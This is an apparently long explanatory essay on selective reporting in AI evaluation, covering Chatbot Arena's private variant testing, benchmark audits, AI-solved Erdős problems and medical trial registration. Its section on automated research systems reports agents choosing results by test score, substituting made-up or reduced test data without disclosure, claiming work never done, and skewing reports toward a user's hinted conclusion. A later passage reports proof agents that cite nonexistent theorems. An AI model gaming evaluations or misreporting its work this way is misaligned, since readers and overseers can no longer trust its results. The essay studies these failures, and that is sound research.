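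The claim that models "cannot" do something covers every reasonable prompt, limit and tool, so one working configuration refutes it. A claim about one configuration is much safer. If a model fails all 25 attempts at a puzzle, its success rate on that puzzle under those rules is unlikely to be above about 11%. Nothing in the dispute shows that Shojaee and colleagues tried other puzzles and left out the ones that models solved. To rule that out, a reader would need a list of everything they tried, as with published successes.

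### Do rankings hold up better than scores?

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt defends benchmarks on different grounds. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, he concedes that scores do not carry over from one dataset to another, but argues that model rankings do, to a surprising degree. His main evidence comes from ImageNet, a benchmark for identifying what is in a photograph. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and certificate* recounts that when Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set in 2019, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the rankings stayed almost the same.

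If rankings are that stable, selective reporting may do less harm than the inflated scores suggest. If every team reports the best of ten runs, all the scores are too high by a similar amount, and the best model still tends to come first. But the ranking can be wrong if teams select to different degrees, because a team that reports the best of ten runs can overtake a team with a better model that ran it only once.

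Chance can also put models in the wrong order even when nobody selects which results to report. ImageNet has tens of thousands of test images, so chance moves a score by only a fraction of a point. For AIME 2025, the averages and standard deviations from Abdin and colleagues' 50 runs can be used to calculate how likely two models are to be ranked in the wrong order when each is run once.

| Higher average | Lower average | Gap (points) | Chance of the wrong order |
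|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 26.5 | below 0.1% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 4.5 | about 25% |
| o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 1.0 | about 44% |

Averaging many runs removes most of this luck, and Hochlehnert and colleagues' averaged results give Hardt's argument some support. They tested R1-Distill 1.5B and nine models that other teams had trained from it. The order of these ten models on AIME 2024 closely matches their order on AIME 2025, with a rank correlation of about 0.85 (1 would mean the same order, 0 no relation). On Minerva, another set of math problems, the ten models score within 5 points of each other, and their order has no clear relation to their order on AIME 2024 (−0.2). Among five versions of Qwen2.5 Math 7B, LIMR came first on AIME 2024 and last on AIME 2025.

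Rankings are therefore reliable when models' scores are far apart, but a paper on a new training method usually compares closely related models. DeepScaleR's gain held up on re-evaluation, yet it would still have scored below its starting model in about 15% of single-run comparisons on AIME 2024.

Hardt does not extend the argument to today's language models. He notes that these models have seen different amounts of material resembling the test, and that when a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, adding a weak model can change the order at the top. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) found that existing benchmarks rank language models in contradictory ways, even when they aim to measure similar skills. They propose giving every model the same training on a benchmark's task before testing it. This measures how models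 perform after equal training, which may differ from how they perform as released. A team could also still repeat the procedure and report its best result.

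## Audits of leaderboards, papers and model announcements

To learn whether teams pick their best results to report, auditors need to know what else the teams ran. The clearest evidence comes from a public leaderboard and from automated research systems. Audits of papers have mostly found only that authors disclose too little for readers to tell whether they selected their results.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

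Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. If models A and B have scores *R*_A and *R*_B, the chance that a voter prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 50 points therefore means winning about 57% of votes, and a lead of 100 points about 64%.

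Companies can also enter unreleased models on Arena under code names. Arena sends them the results privately and shows a score on the leaderboard only if the company releases that model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues tried to count these hidden entries. Between January and March 2025 they collected about 5,800 battles, along with the anonymous models' answers about their identity. They traced 10 private variants to Google and 27 to Meta, all 27 tested in the month before Meta released Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for models that read images. No academic laboratory had any private variants.

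Singh and colleagues could not see the private variants' scores. They documented that Meta tried dozens of variants whose results the public never saw, but not that Meta used Arena scores to decide which one to release. Several of them also had a stake in the findings because they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that Arena showed one of Cohere's models to voters less often than rival models.

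### How much the best variant gains

To estimate how much private testing raises a score, Singh and colleagues simulated variants with an average true score of 1,200 and recorded the highest measured score. With 20 variants, it was about 50 points higher than with a single entry. (A summary box in the same paper gives about 100 points for ten variants, which may be left over from an earlier version.) The best of 20 draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 50 points implies that the measured scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points. The gain depends on this spread, and LMArena's operators object in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it was an arbitrary choice. They estimate a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

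The two estimates measure different things, so they conflict less than they appear to. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high. The operators' 11 points are therefore close to what luck alone would produce. The simulated 50 points also include real differences between variants. If each variant had 1,000 votes, the standard error would be 11 points and, by the formula for choosing among prompts, about 42 of the 50 points would be real and 8 would be luck.

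Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the live site by entering two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but a company benefits from this noise when it enters several variants and publishes only the best score. Singh and colleagues then entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. These versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so voters probably did prefer one version to the other.

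LMArena argues that helping a company find its best model is useful, and that any large gain must come from a better model. If most of the gain is real, the chosen variant's published score is only slightly too high, but the ranking can still mislead. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, a company with weaker models on average overtook a stronger rival by testing several variants while the rival entered only one. More votes would not correct this, because voters do prefer the first company's best variant to the rival's only entry.

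A variant can also please Arena's voters without being better at anything else. In April 2025 Arena explained that Meta had customised the version of Llama 4 Maverick on Arena's leaderboard to appeal to human voters. Arena said in the same statement, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), that Meta should have made this clearer. It then added the version that people could download. The problem was worse than a lucky draw for readers who took the first score as a measure of the released model, because the score belonged to a different configuration.

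Private entries also give a company more of the prompts that Arena's users type. When Singh and colleagues went from one variant to three, the share of prompts they collected more than tripled. In their training experiments, raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark built to resemble the site, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena points out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with a language model as judge, so the size of the gain may not carry over to human voters.

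### What the operators changed

Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish the score of every variant, including private ones, and to limit how many each company may test at once, for example to three. LMArena answered that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could enter as many variants as capacity allowed. It had helped Cohere test nine models since January 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI had tested. It also promised to state explicitly in a future policy that everyone may test several variants, which suggests that the existing policy had not made this clear.

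Arena first responded on social media that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Willison objected that a company could still test dozens of models and release the one with the highest score. The rule prevents a company from attaching one variant's score to another, but it doesn't disclose how many variants the company tested.

The operators did change how they label new scores. In their reply they promised that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, they would mark its score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. By April 2026 the rule covered every model tested anonymously. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls such a score "preliminary" until the released model has received enough fresh votes, though the policy gives no number. Fresh votes reduce the effect of luck, but they don't remove it unless Arena discards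 the old votes. If 50 identical variants had 3,000 votes each, adding 2,000 fresh votes to the winner's total would reduce its excess from 14 points to about 9.

Arena adopted neither of the two main proposals. Companies may still test multiple variants, see the results privately and withdraw a model during testing. If a model is already public, however, Arena will not stop a test once it has begun and always releases the score. The total number of hidden results is unknown. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 400 public models and more than 300 pre-release tests, but it doesn't list the tests by company or give their scores, and some of the models tested before release later appeared on the leaderboard.

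### What papers leave out

An auditor can check whether a paper describes the runs it reports, but cannot count the hidden ones from the paper alone. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, published in May 2026, reports one auditor's reading of twelve well-known papers that introduced benchmarks. The auditor gave each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 in up to five fields: the version and subset of the benchmark, the harness, the settings used to run the models, the cost, and a breakdown of failures.

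| | Agent benchmarks (8 papers) | Older static benchmarks (4 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version and subset | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | 0.44 | not applicable |
| Settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average score per paper | 0.38 | 0.66 |

Some of these scores are debatable. MBPP, a set of programming problems, received full marks for cost because its paper reported training compute, while SWE-bench received zero although its paper also reported training time. Leaving out cost narrows the gap between the two groups only a little, to 0.47 against 0.71. A second auditor might still change several scores, and twelve papers are too few to represent the field.

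The auditor found omissions but no false statements, so the low scores show only non-disclosure. A perfect score would not rule out selective reporting either, because none of the five fields covers how many other configurations the authors tried. The sample also consists of papers that introduced benchmarks, and teams that later claim record scores on those benchmarks have more reason to report selectively.

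A much larger review found that most benchmark papers also lack the statistics readers need to judge one model's lead over another. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 articles from six leading conferences and selected 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. They were mainly interested in construct validity, or whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Twenty-nine experts coded the papers. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53% offered evidence that their benchmark measured the intended ability. In 12%, the questions came only from readily available datasets.

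The reviewers worked from the published articles, so they could not know whether researchers had calculated uncertainty for the other 84% and left it out. Their coding was also imperfect. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even with a generous allowance for coding mistakes, most papers would still lack error bars. Without error bars, readers cannot tell whether a lead is small enough for selection to explain, though missing error bars are not evidence of selection.

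A model announcement may leave out whole benchmarks. Outsiders can recover some of the missing results by running the model on those benchmarks, as in the re-evaluation of OpenThinker2 described earlier. That single case does not show how often developers leave out unfavourable tests.

Even when two sources name the same benchmark and model, their scores may not be comparable. The audit of twelve papers began because a paper and a blog post gave scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model on SWE-bench Verified. The two sources had used different harnesses, and the official harness had changed in the meantime. The auditors considered both reports reasonable, but after an afternoon of reading they still didn't know which score to cite. If a developer had tried both harnesses and announced only the higher score, its report would have looked the same to readers.

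### Research systems that choose among their own results

Some AI systems now plan experiments, run them and write the paper, so they also decide which results to report. Unlike human researchers, they can be given the same decision hundreds of times. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems this way, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task that the systems could not have seen in training, in which a program must learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes.

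Machine-learning researchers usually fit a model on a training set, choose between versions on a validation set, and use the test set only once, at the end. Luo and colleagues took 20 research projects and picked five candidate experiments from each, ranked from best to worst on all three sets. They asked each system ten times per project to choose the most promising candidate. Then they reversed the test scores, so the candidate that did best in training and validation had the worst test score, and asked again.

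| Candidate's rank in training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

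Only the test scores had changed, so the systems must have used them to choose. The AI Scientist v2 picked the worst candidate in almost half the trials, because that candidate now had the best test score. This is direct evidence of selection, though under artificial conditions. A real experiment would rarely do badly in training and very well on the test, and a careful researcher who saw that pattern would suspect a mistake.

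Luo and colleagues did not measure how much this habit inflates a published score. Their test set had 10,000 items, so choosing the best of five equally good candidates would add only about 0.6 points to a score near 50%, compared with 11 points on the earlier 30-question test.

Other choices were biased in less predictable ways. When Luo and colleagues offered 20 datasets of varying difficulty, Agent Laboratory usually chose the first four on the list, whatever they were. The AI Scientist v2 chose evenly across difficulty levels, but when it also had the best previous score on each dataset, the share of its choices from the easiest group rose from 18% to 47%. Neither system picked the more flattering of two equally suitable measures of accuracy.

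In another experiment, Luo and colleagues secretly gave 20% or 30% of the test items the wrong label, so that even a program that learned the rule perfectly could score only about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100% in four of 20 runs. It had replaced the test data with a smaller sample or with data it made up, and its papers did not always disclose this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs. The systems seem to have done this to speed up the experiments rather than to raise scores, but the papers would still have misled readers.

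A user's wording can also affect what an agent reports. *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026), a guide for users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, summarises an experiment in which the prompt hinted at the hoped-for conclusion. According to the guide, the share of verdicts supporting the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%, because the agent kept the same statistical analysis but changed which results it reported. If that account is accurate, an agent can report results selectively even when the user hasn't asked it to.

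Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, argues that automated systems will also amplify the selection bias already present in the papers they read. Chauhan estimates that searching the literature, summarising it and grading the results could together multiply that bias by 2.18. This figure is the product of three assumed factors, 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, based loosely on studies of other problems, including work on the TESS archive. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has measured those factors in a working research system.

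### Papers about work that never happened

Fabrication is a different fault from selective reporting, and a recent audit of AI agents found it in most of the papers they wrote. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents by having them write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. The original papers' authors proposed the directions and set the conditions for success. Of the 135 resulting papers, 114 failed the integrity check and none met all the conditions. The most common faults were claims of work the agents never did, descriptions that did not match the code, and numbers that contradicted the agents' own records.

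An experiment that never took place leaves no unreported result, so these failures don't measure the file-drawer problem. The rate also depends on a strict rule. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a paper had to satisfy every item in the integrity check, so one failed item counted the same as a largely invented study. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, graded each paper four times. It was also one of the nine agents and wrote 11 of the 21 papers that passed, so some of its lead could come from bias toward its own work.

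Lee and colleagues could detect these faults because they had the agents' code and logs. Luo and colleagues tested how much such records help. For each type of fault, they gave a language model 200 projects, half of them affected, and asked it to identify the affected ones. For selection by test score, it was right 53.5% of the time with only the paper, barely better than guessing. With the logs and code, it was right 70% of the time, flagging 67% of the affected projects and 27% of the others.

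At those rates, if one paper in ten had selected by test score, only about 22% of the flagged papers would have done so. A journal could use the method to decide which papers to examine more closely, but not which to reject. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require logs and code for every paper that an AI system writes. But the log would cover only the run that produced the paper. If a user ran the system ten times and submitted the most impressive paper, the journal would not receive the logs of the other nine runs.

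## Failures and successes on open mathematics problems

In mathematics, some researchers have begun to publish how many problems a model failed to solve. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explained on Mastodon in January why such counts are rare. A company whose model makes no progress on an open problem has little reason to say so, and the failures that people do report spread less widely than the successes. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay based on his lecture to that summer's International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) added that announcements often omit the number of attempts, the computing power used, the human help, and how much of the solution had already been published.

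Most of the counts so far concern problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left thousands of them when he died in 1996. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps an online list, which had 565 solved problems and 652 open ones when Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* appeared. Some of the open problems are famous, and others have had little attention. A few listed as open had already been solved. On Christmas morning 2025, two enthusiasts announced that a language model had solved problem 333, but within hours someone else pointed out that Erdős had solved it himself in 1977.

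### From 700 problems to five new solutions

In his January post, Tao recommended a database in which Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven record both successes and failures of leading models on open problems. From that record, he estimated the success rate on Erdős problems at "a percentage point or two". At that rate, models would still solve about 6 to 12 of the more than 600 open problems.

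A 1.5% success rate could mean that a model has a 1.5% chance of solving any problem on each independent attempt, in which case 100 attempts at each problem would solve 78% of them. It could also mean that 1.5% of the problems are easy and the rest are too hard for the model, in which case further attempts would add nothing. Tao's view was closer to the second. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*, he estimated that one to two percent of the open problems were simple enough for the tools of the time to solve with little human help.

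Later that month, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) published *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, a fuller account of one large trial. They ran an agent built on Google's Gemini model on 700 problems that Bloom's list marked as open. A language model checked the answers and discarded most of them, and mathematicians graded the rest.

| Stage | Problems | Share of 700 |
|---|---|---|
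| Attempted | 700 | 100% |
| Answer passed the automatic check | 212 | 30% |
| Answer clear enough to grade | 200 | 29% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9% |
| Correct and meaningful | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new solution | 5 | 0.7% |

The mathematicians found that 137 of the 200 graded answers were flawed, so the automatic check had passed about two wrong answers for every correct one. Another 50 were correct but missed the point of the question. Announcing 63 correct answers to open problems would have been literally true but would have overstated the number of new solutions by a factor of twelve.

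*From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that even the 13 meaningful answers do not give a success rate for proofs. Eight of them matched solutions that were already in the literature, and nobody had checked that all 700 problems were really open. A revision in early February reclassified one of the new solutions as a rediscovery, which left five, and Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, counts only four. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems they solved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard.

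### Nine of 353 formal statements

In May a second Google DeepMind team avoided the grading problem by requiring proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, ran their agent on all 353 statements about Erdős problems that an open library had translated into Lean. The agent revised its draft proofs in repeated sessions and stopped after 3,000 sessions if it had not found a proof. It solved nine statements, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars each.

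Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that this cost leaves out the 344 failures. If every search had cost $300, the total would have been about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each statement solved. The true figure is probably higher, because the failed searches ran until they reached the limit.

The count of nine successes also depends on what counts as a problem. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, found that the nine statements belong to seven problems and that the agent unambiguously resolved four of them. For a fifth, the answer depends on which of several meanings of "density" Erdős had in mind. The other two remain open, because the agent settled only some parts of one and a variant of the other.

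Tsoukalas and colleagues then tested a much simpler agent on the nine statements that the first agent had solved. It could solve all nine, though at a higher cost on the hardest. They did not test it on the other 344 statements, some of which it might have solved, so the comparison cannot show which agent is better at open problems in general.

### OpenAI's releases

In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from an unreleased model and put the total cost of finding them at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent money on without finding a solution. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, repeated a rumour that the company had tried about 500 problems. The rumour may be wrong, but if OpenAI had made 500 attempts at $200 each, the ten solutions would have cost $100,000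 rather than $2,000.

OpenAI did report how many problems it had attempted for its next large collection. On 6 October it posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or partial results on 372 problems, and said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*. That is a success rate of about 9.3% if partial results count as successes. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI presented 63% of the 372 results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. A complete Lean proof accompanied 42%.

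| What counts as a success | Problems | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported result | 372 | 9.3% |
| Full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Result with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The company also repaired fourteen others within days. These corrections give only a minimum number of mistakes, since few people can have read many of the manuscripts by then. Liu reports that a checking agent found mistakes in each of 11 manuscripts from the release, but that number comes from a table of selected results for Liu's own systems, so it is not an error rate for the release.

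OpenAI said that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). The 9.3% is therefore probably close to a pass@1 score, though some problems may have had more attempts. Leech and colleagues note that only ten of the proofs came with their prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. They also estimate, very roughly, that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If the failures cost as much as the successes, OpenAI spent about $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem on which it reported a result.

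### FrontierMath Erdős

Bloom had criticised the use of his list as a benchmark because its problems vary so much in difficulty and AI had mostly solved obscure ones. For FrontierMath Erdős, he therefore chose 68 open conjectures in advance, each important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. In September 2026, he and Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI, a research group that tests models, reported how five models had done with one attempt at each conjecture. On each attempt, the model had 72 hours and a budget of $300 to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean without human help.

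A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, number 74 for $218 and number 126 for $247. The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that GPT-6 Astra's run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solution.

### Why problem 1 did not count

GPT-6 Astra's disproof of problem 1, during the same run, was the most newsworthy of the three results. Erdős posed the problem in 1931, when he was 18, and called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different subsets have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set must grow at least in proportion to 2^*n*, where *n* is the size of the set. GPT-6 Astra showed that it can grow more slowly.

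Adamczewski and Bloom left the disproof of problem 1 out of the score because it exceeded the $300 budget. They had measured GPT-6 Astra's spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's, and Sol's turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that stopped at an apparent $300 had really cost $545 to $572. After recalculating every attempt at the right prices, Adamczewski and Bloom found that the disproof had cost $405. Counting it would have raised the score from 3% to 4%.

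The correction had no effect on the failures, since a model that failed with $550 would presumably have failed with $300 as well. However, it could not undo the effects of showing the model the wrong balance during the run. The budget tool showed about $140 remaining when the true budget had run out. If the model had seen the correct balance, it might have worked faster, or given up on a promising approach too early. The overspending also affects the cost of the run. Sixty-five failures at around $560 each come to more than $36,000, so the figure of $20,000 seems to be what the run would have cost if every attempt had stopped on budget.

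### Five solutions for $220,000

Adamczewski and Bloom made many more attempts with GPT-6 Astra, often with larger budgets or a different harness, and reported them separately from the score. Across all attempts, the model solved five of the 68 conjectures, at a cost of more than $220,000.

| Problem | Attempts | Solved | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 | 6 | $47 to $271 |
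| 126 | 4 | 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 3 | 1 | $363 |
| 571 | 3 | 1 | $617 |

A company could have reported any one of several figures from this work without saying anything false.

| Figure reported alone | Impression it gives | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 68 solved | The model almost always fails | It solves more when it has more money and more attempts |
| 5 of 68 solved | More than twice the success rate | Eleven times the spending, with unequal numbers of attempts |
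| An open problem solved for $47 | Research mathematics is very cheap | The other attempts at the same problem cost up to $271, and 63 conjectures remained unsolved |
| 10 successes in 10 attempts | The model is fully reliable | Those are the attempts at problems 74 and 126 only |

The score of 2 in 68 is suitable for comparing models, because all five worked under the same rules, but it is imprecise. If the conjectures were a random sample of similar problems, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.4% to 10%, and the difference between two solutions and none could easily be luck. Repeated attempts are evidence that GPT-6 Astra's first successes, on problems 74 and 126, were not luck. It solved them in all eight later attempts, each time for less than $300, while each of the other four models had failed at both.

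The total of five solutions is closer to a pass@*k* score, but with a different *k* for each conjecture. It shows that the model could solve some problems even though a single $300 attempt would usually fail. The model made two to five attempts at each of 56 of the unsolved conjectures, and all 172 attempts failed. Three failures at one conjecture are weak evidence, but the 172 failures together suggest that the model's average chance of success on these 56 conjectures was below 2% per attempt.

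### Why the rates do not form a trend

Put in order of date, the published rates seem to show steady progress.

| Record (2026) | Tried | Solved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, January | 700 problems | 5 | 0.7% |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues, May | 353 statements | 9 | 2.5% |
| Adamczewski and Bloom, September | 68 conjectures | 2 | 2.9% |
| OpenAI, October | about 4,000 problems | 372 | 9.3% |

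Models improved over those months, but these four rates don't show how much, because the choice of problems alone can change a rate by more than the full range in the table. Tsoukalas and colleagues also ran their agent on 492 open conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences and proved 44 of them, or 9%. On a small set from algebraic geometry, it solved two of the four open problems. The same agent therefore had a success rate of 2.5%, 9% or 50%, depending on the set of problems.

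The change from May to September probably understates the progress, because Tsoukalas and colleagues tried every statement that volunteers had happened to translate, while Bloom picked conjectures for their importance and apparent difficulty. OpenAI's 9.3%, however, includes partial results, which would have counted as failures on FrontierMath Erdős. Leech and colleagues compare the 9.3% with a 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. That drop is not evidence that the company's models had become worse.

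A list of open problems also gets harder as people solve the easy ones. Suppose 10 of 100 open problems are easy and a model solves exactly those. They come off the list, and a better model that solves two of the remaining 90 will have a success rate of about 2%, compared with the first model's 10%. A trend in success rates is meaningful only if successive models work on the same problems with the same budget. FrontierMath Erdős allows this, at least until published solutions enter the training data of later models. Adamczewski and Bloom propose dropping any conjecture that somebody solved before a model's training data ends, and comparing all models on the rest.

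### Does a checked proof need a denominator?

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude and released it in Lean. Liu reports that it is about 17 million lines long. The proof's validity does not depend on Claude's failures on other problems, so readers can judge the claim that a proof exists without knowing how many problems Claude attempted. Tao makes a similar point about authors, writing that the correctness of a formally verified proof no longer depends on their reputation or diligence.

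This argument is strongest when a computer checks the proof. When people or language models check it, the number of attempts matters even for an existence claim. Suppose a model writes solutions to 4,000 problems, 40 of the solutions are correct, and a careful reader accepts all the correct ones and 5% of the others. The reader will accept 198 wrong solutions along with the 40 correct ones, so a solution that passes the check is still probably wrong. Reporting the number of attempts lets readers see this danger, which the automatic check in Feng and colleagues' study illustrates. A Lean proof avoids the danger, although somebody still has to confirm that the Lean statement expresses the intended problem, as experts did after each success in Tsoukalas and colleagues' study.

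Adamczewski and Bloom give the main reply: announced solutions are "a numerator without a denominator" and so do not show the success rate or the cost. Their own solutions in the protocol run cost less than $250 each, but the whole run cost about forty times as much per solution. Even that average is a poor guide for a mathematician interested in one particular conjecture, who needs the results for each problem, including the failures. GPT-6 Astra could settle problem 126 for about $250 on every attempt, while every attempt at most of the other conjectures failed.

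Forecasts also require a count of all attempts, including failures, but a success rate for current models is not enough to predict how quickly later ones will improve. In January, Tao took the rate of one or two percent as a sign that the median Erdős problem was still out of reach. That rate may well have been accurate for the models people had tried. Four months later, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, one of the most famous on Bloom's list, and by September GPT-6 Astra had disproved problem 1.

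Records of failure can also show why a model fails. Tsoukalas and colleagues read their agent's best drafts for a random sample of the problems it failed to solve. Often the agent had moved the whole difficulty into one unproved step that restated the theorem in slightly different words, and it kept doing this even when prompted not to. Other drafts relied on theorems that the agent described as well known but that did not exist.

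## What registration changed in medicine and the social sciences

The failure counts in mathematics exist because a few teams chose to publish them. Medicine relies less on voluntary disclosure, because laws and journal rules now require researchers to register many clinical trials publicly. Psychologists and economists have adopted similar practices, mostly by choice.

### Four ways to commit in advance

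A trial registry is a public list of trials. ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US government opened in 2000, now holds over half a million entries, according to Vaccaro. Each entry describes a trial's purpose and design and names its primary outcome, the measurement that will decide whether the treatment worked. In 2004 an international committee of medical journal editors announced that its journals would publish only trials registered in advance. The next year, the registration rate rose by 73% in five months. A 2007 US law required registration for many trials and called for a public database of their results.

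A registry shows that a trial exists, so anyone who finds the entry but no paper knows a result is missing. Hilda Bastian, in PLOS Blogs' *Study Preregistration and Avoiding the Methods Fetish/Demonization Trap* (2024), points out that this works only where nearly everyone registers. People also have to check the registry. In anaesthesiology, the worst field in one comparison she cites, only 12% of systematic reviews included a search of trial registries.

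To preregister a study, researchers file a time-stamped public plan before the data exist, stating their hypotheses and how they will test them. This is meant to prevent p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until a result becomes significant, and HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known), in which they present an unexpected pattern as one they had predicted.

A preregistration may be only a few lines long. A detailed analysis plan specifies choices that a short preregistration leaves open, such as which participants to exclude, how to treat missing answers and which test decides each hypothesis.

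Researchers who register even the most detailed plan are not obliged to publish their results. Peter Clayson's team found 385 registered studies that record the brain's electrical activity, of which 92 had so far led to published papers, according to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*. Some of the other 293 may still be under way.

A registered report adds a journal's commitment to publish the paper whatever the results, provided that the authors follow an approved plan. In Stage 1, before collecting data, the authors submit their hypotheses, methods and analysis plan, and reviewers can ask for changes. If the editors are satisfied, they make this commitment, called acceptance in principle. After running the study, the authors submit a Stage 2 paper with the results. Reviewers check that the authors kept to the plan and that the conclusions follow from the data, but they cannot reject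 the paper because the results are disappointing. As *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025) explains, the authors may add unplanned analyses at this stage, but they can make only minor changes to the plan, and only with the editors' approval. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it.

| Arrangement | What it makes public or fixes in advance | What can still go unreported |
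|---|---|---|
| Trial registry | The trial's existence and its main outcome | Most choices in the analysis, and the results if nobody enforces the rules |
| Short preregistration | The hypotheses and main tests | Whole studies, and analyses that the plan did not rule out |
| Detailed analysis plan | Nearly every choice in the analysis | Whole studies |
| Registered report | The analysis and the journal's decision to publish | Pilot studies before Stage 1, and papers that authors withdraw |

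### Antidepressants before and after the new rules

To sell a drug in the United States, a company must report the results of all its main trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency receives the plans before the trials begin, so a company cannot hide a trial or change its main outcome without the agency noticing. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files with the published articles on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, did the same for 30 trials of four newer drugs, approved between 2008 and 2013. They counted a trial as accurately reported if a journal article agreed with the FDA's verdict on it.

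| | Older drugs | Newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Positive trials accurately reported | nearly all | 15 of 15 |
| Other trials accurately reported | 4 of 37 (11%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Average effect in the FDA files (standard deviations) | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Average effect in the journals (standard deviations) | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Inflation | 0.10 (32%) | 0.05 (21%) |

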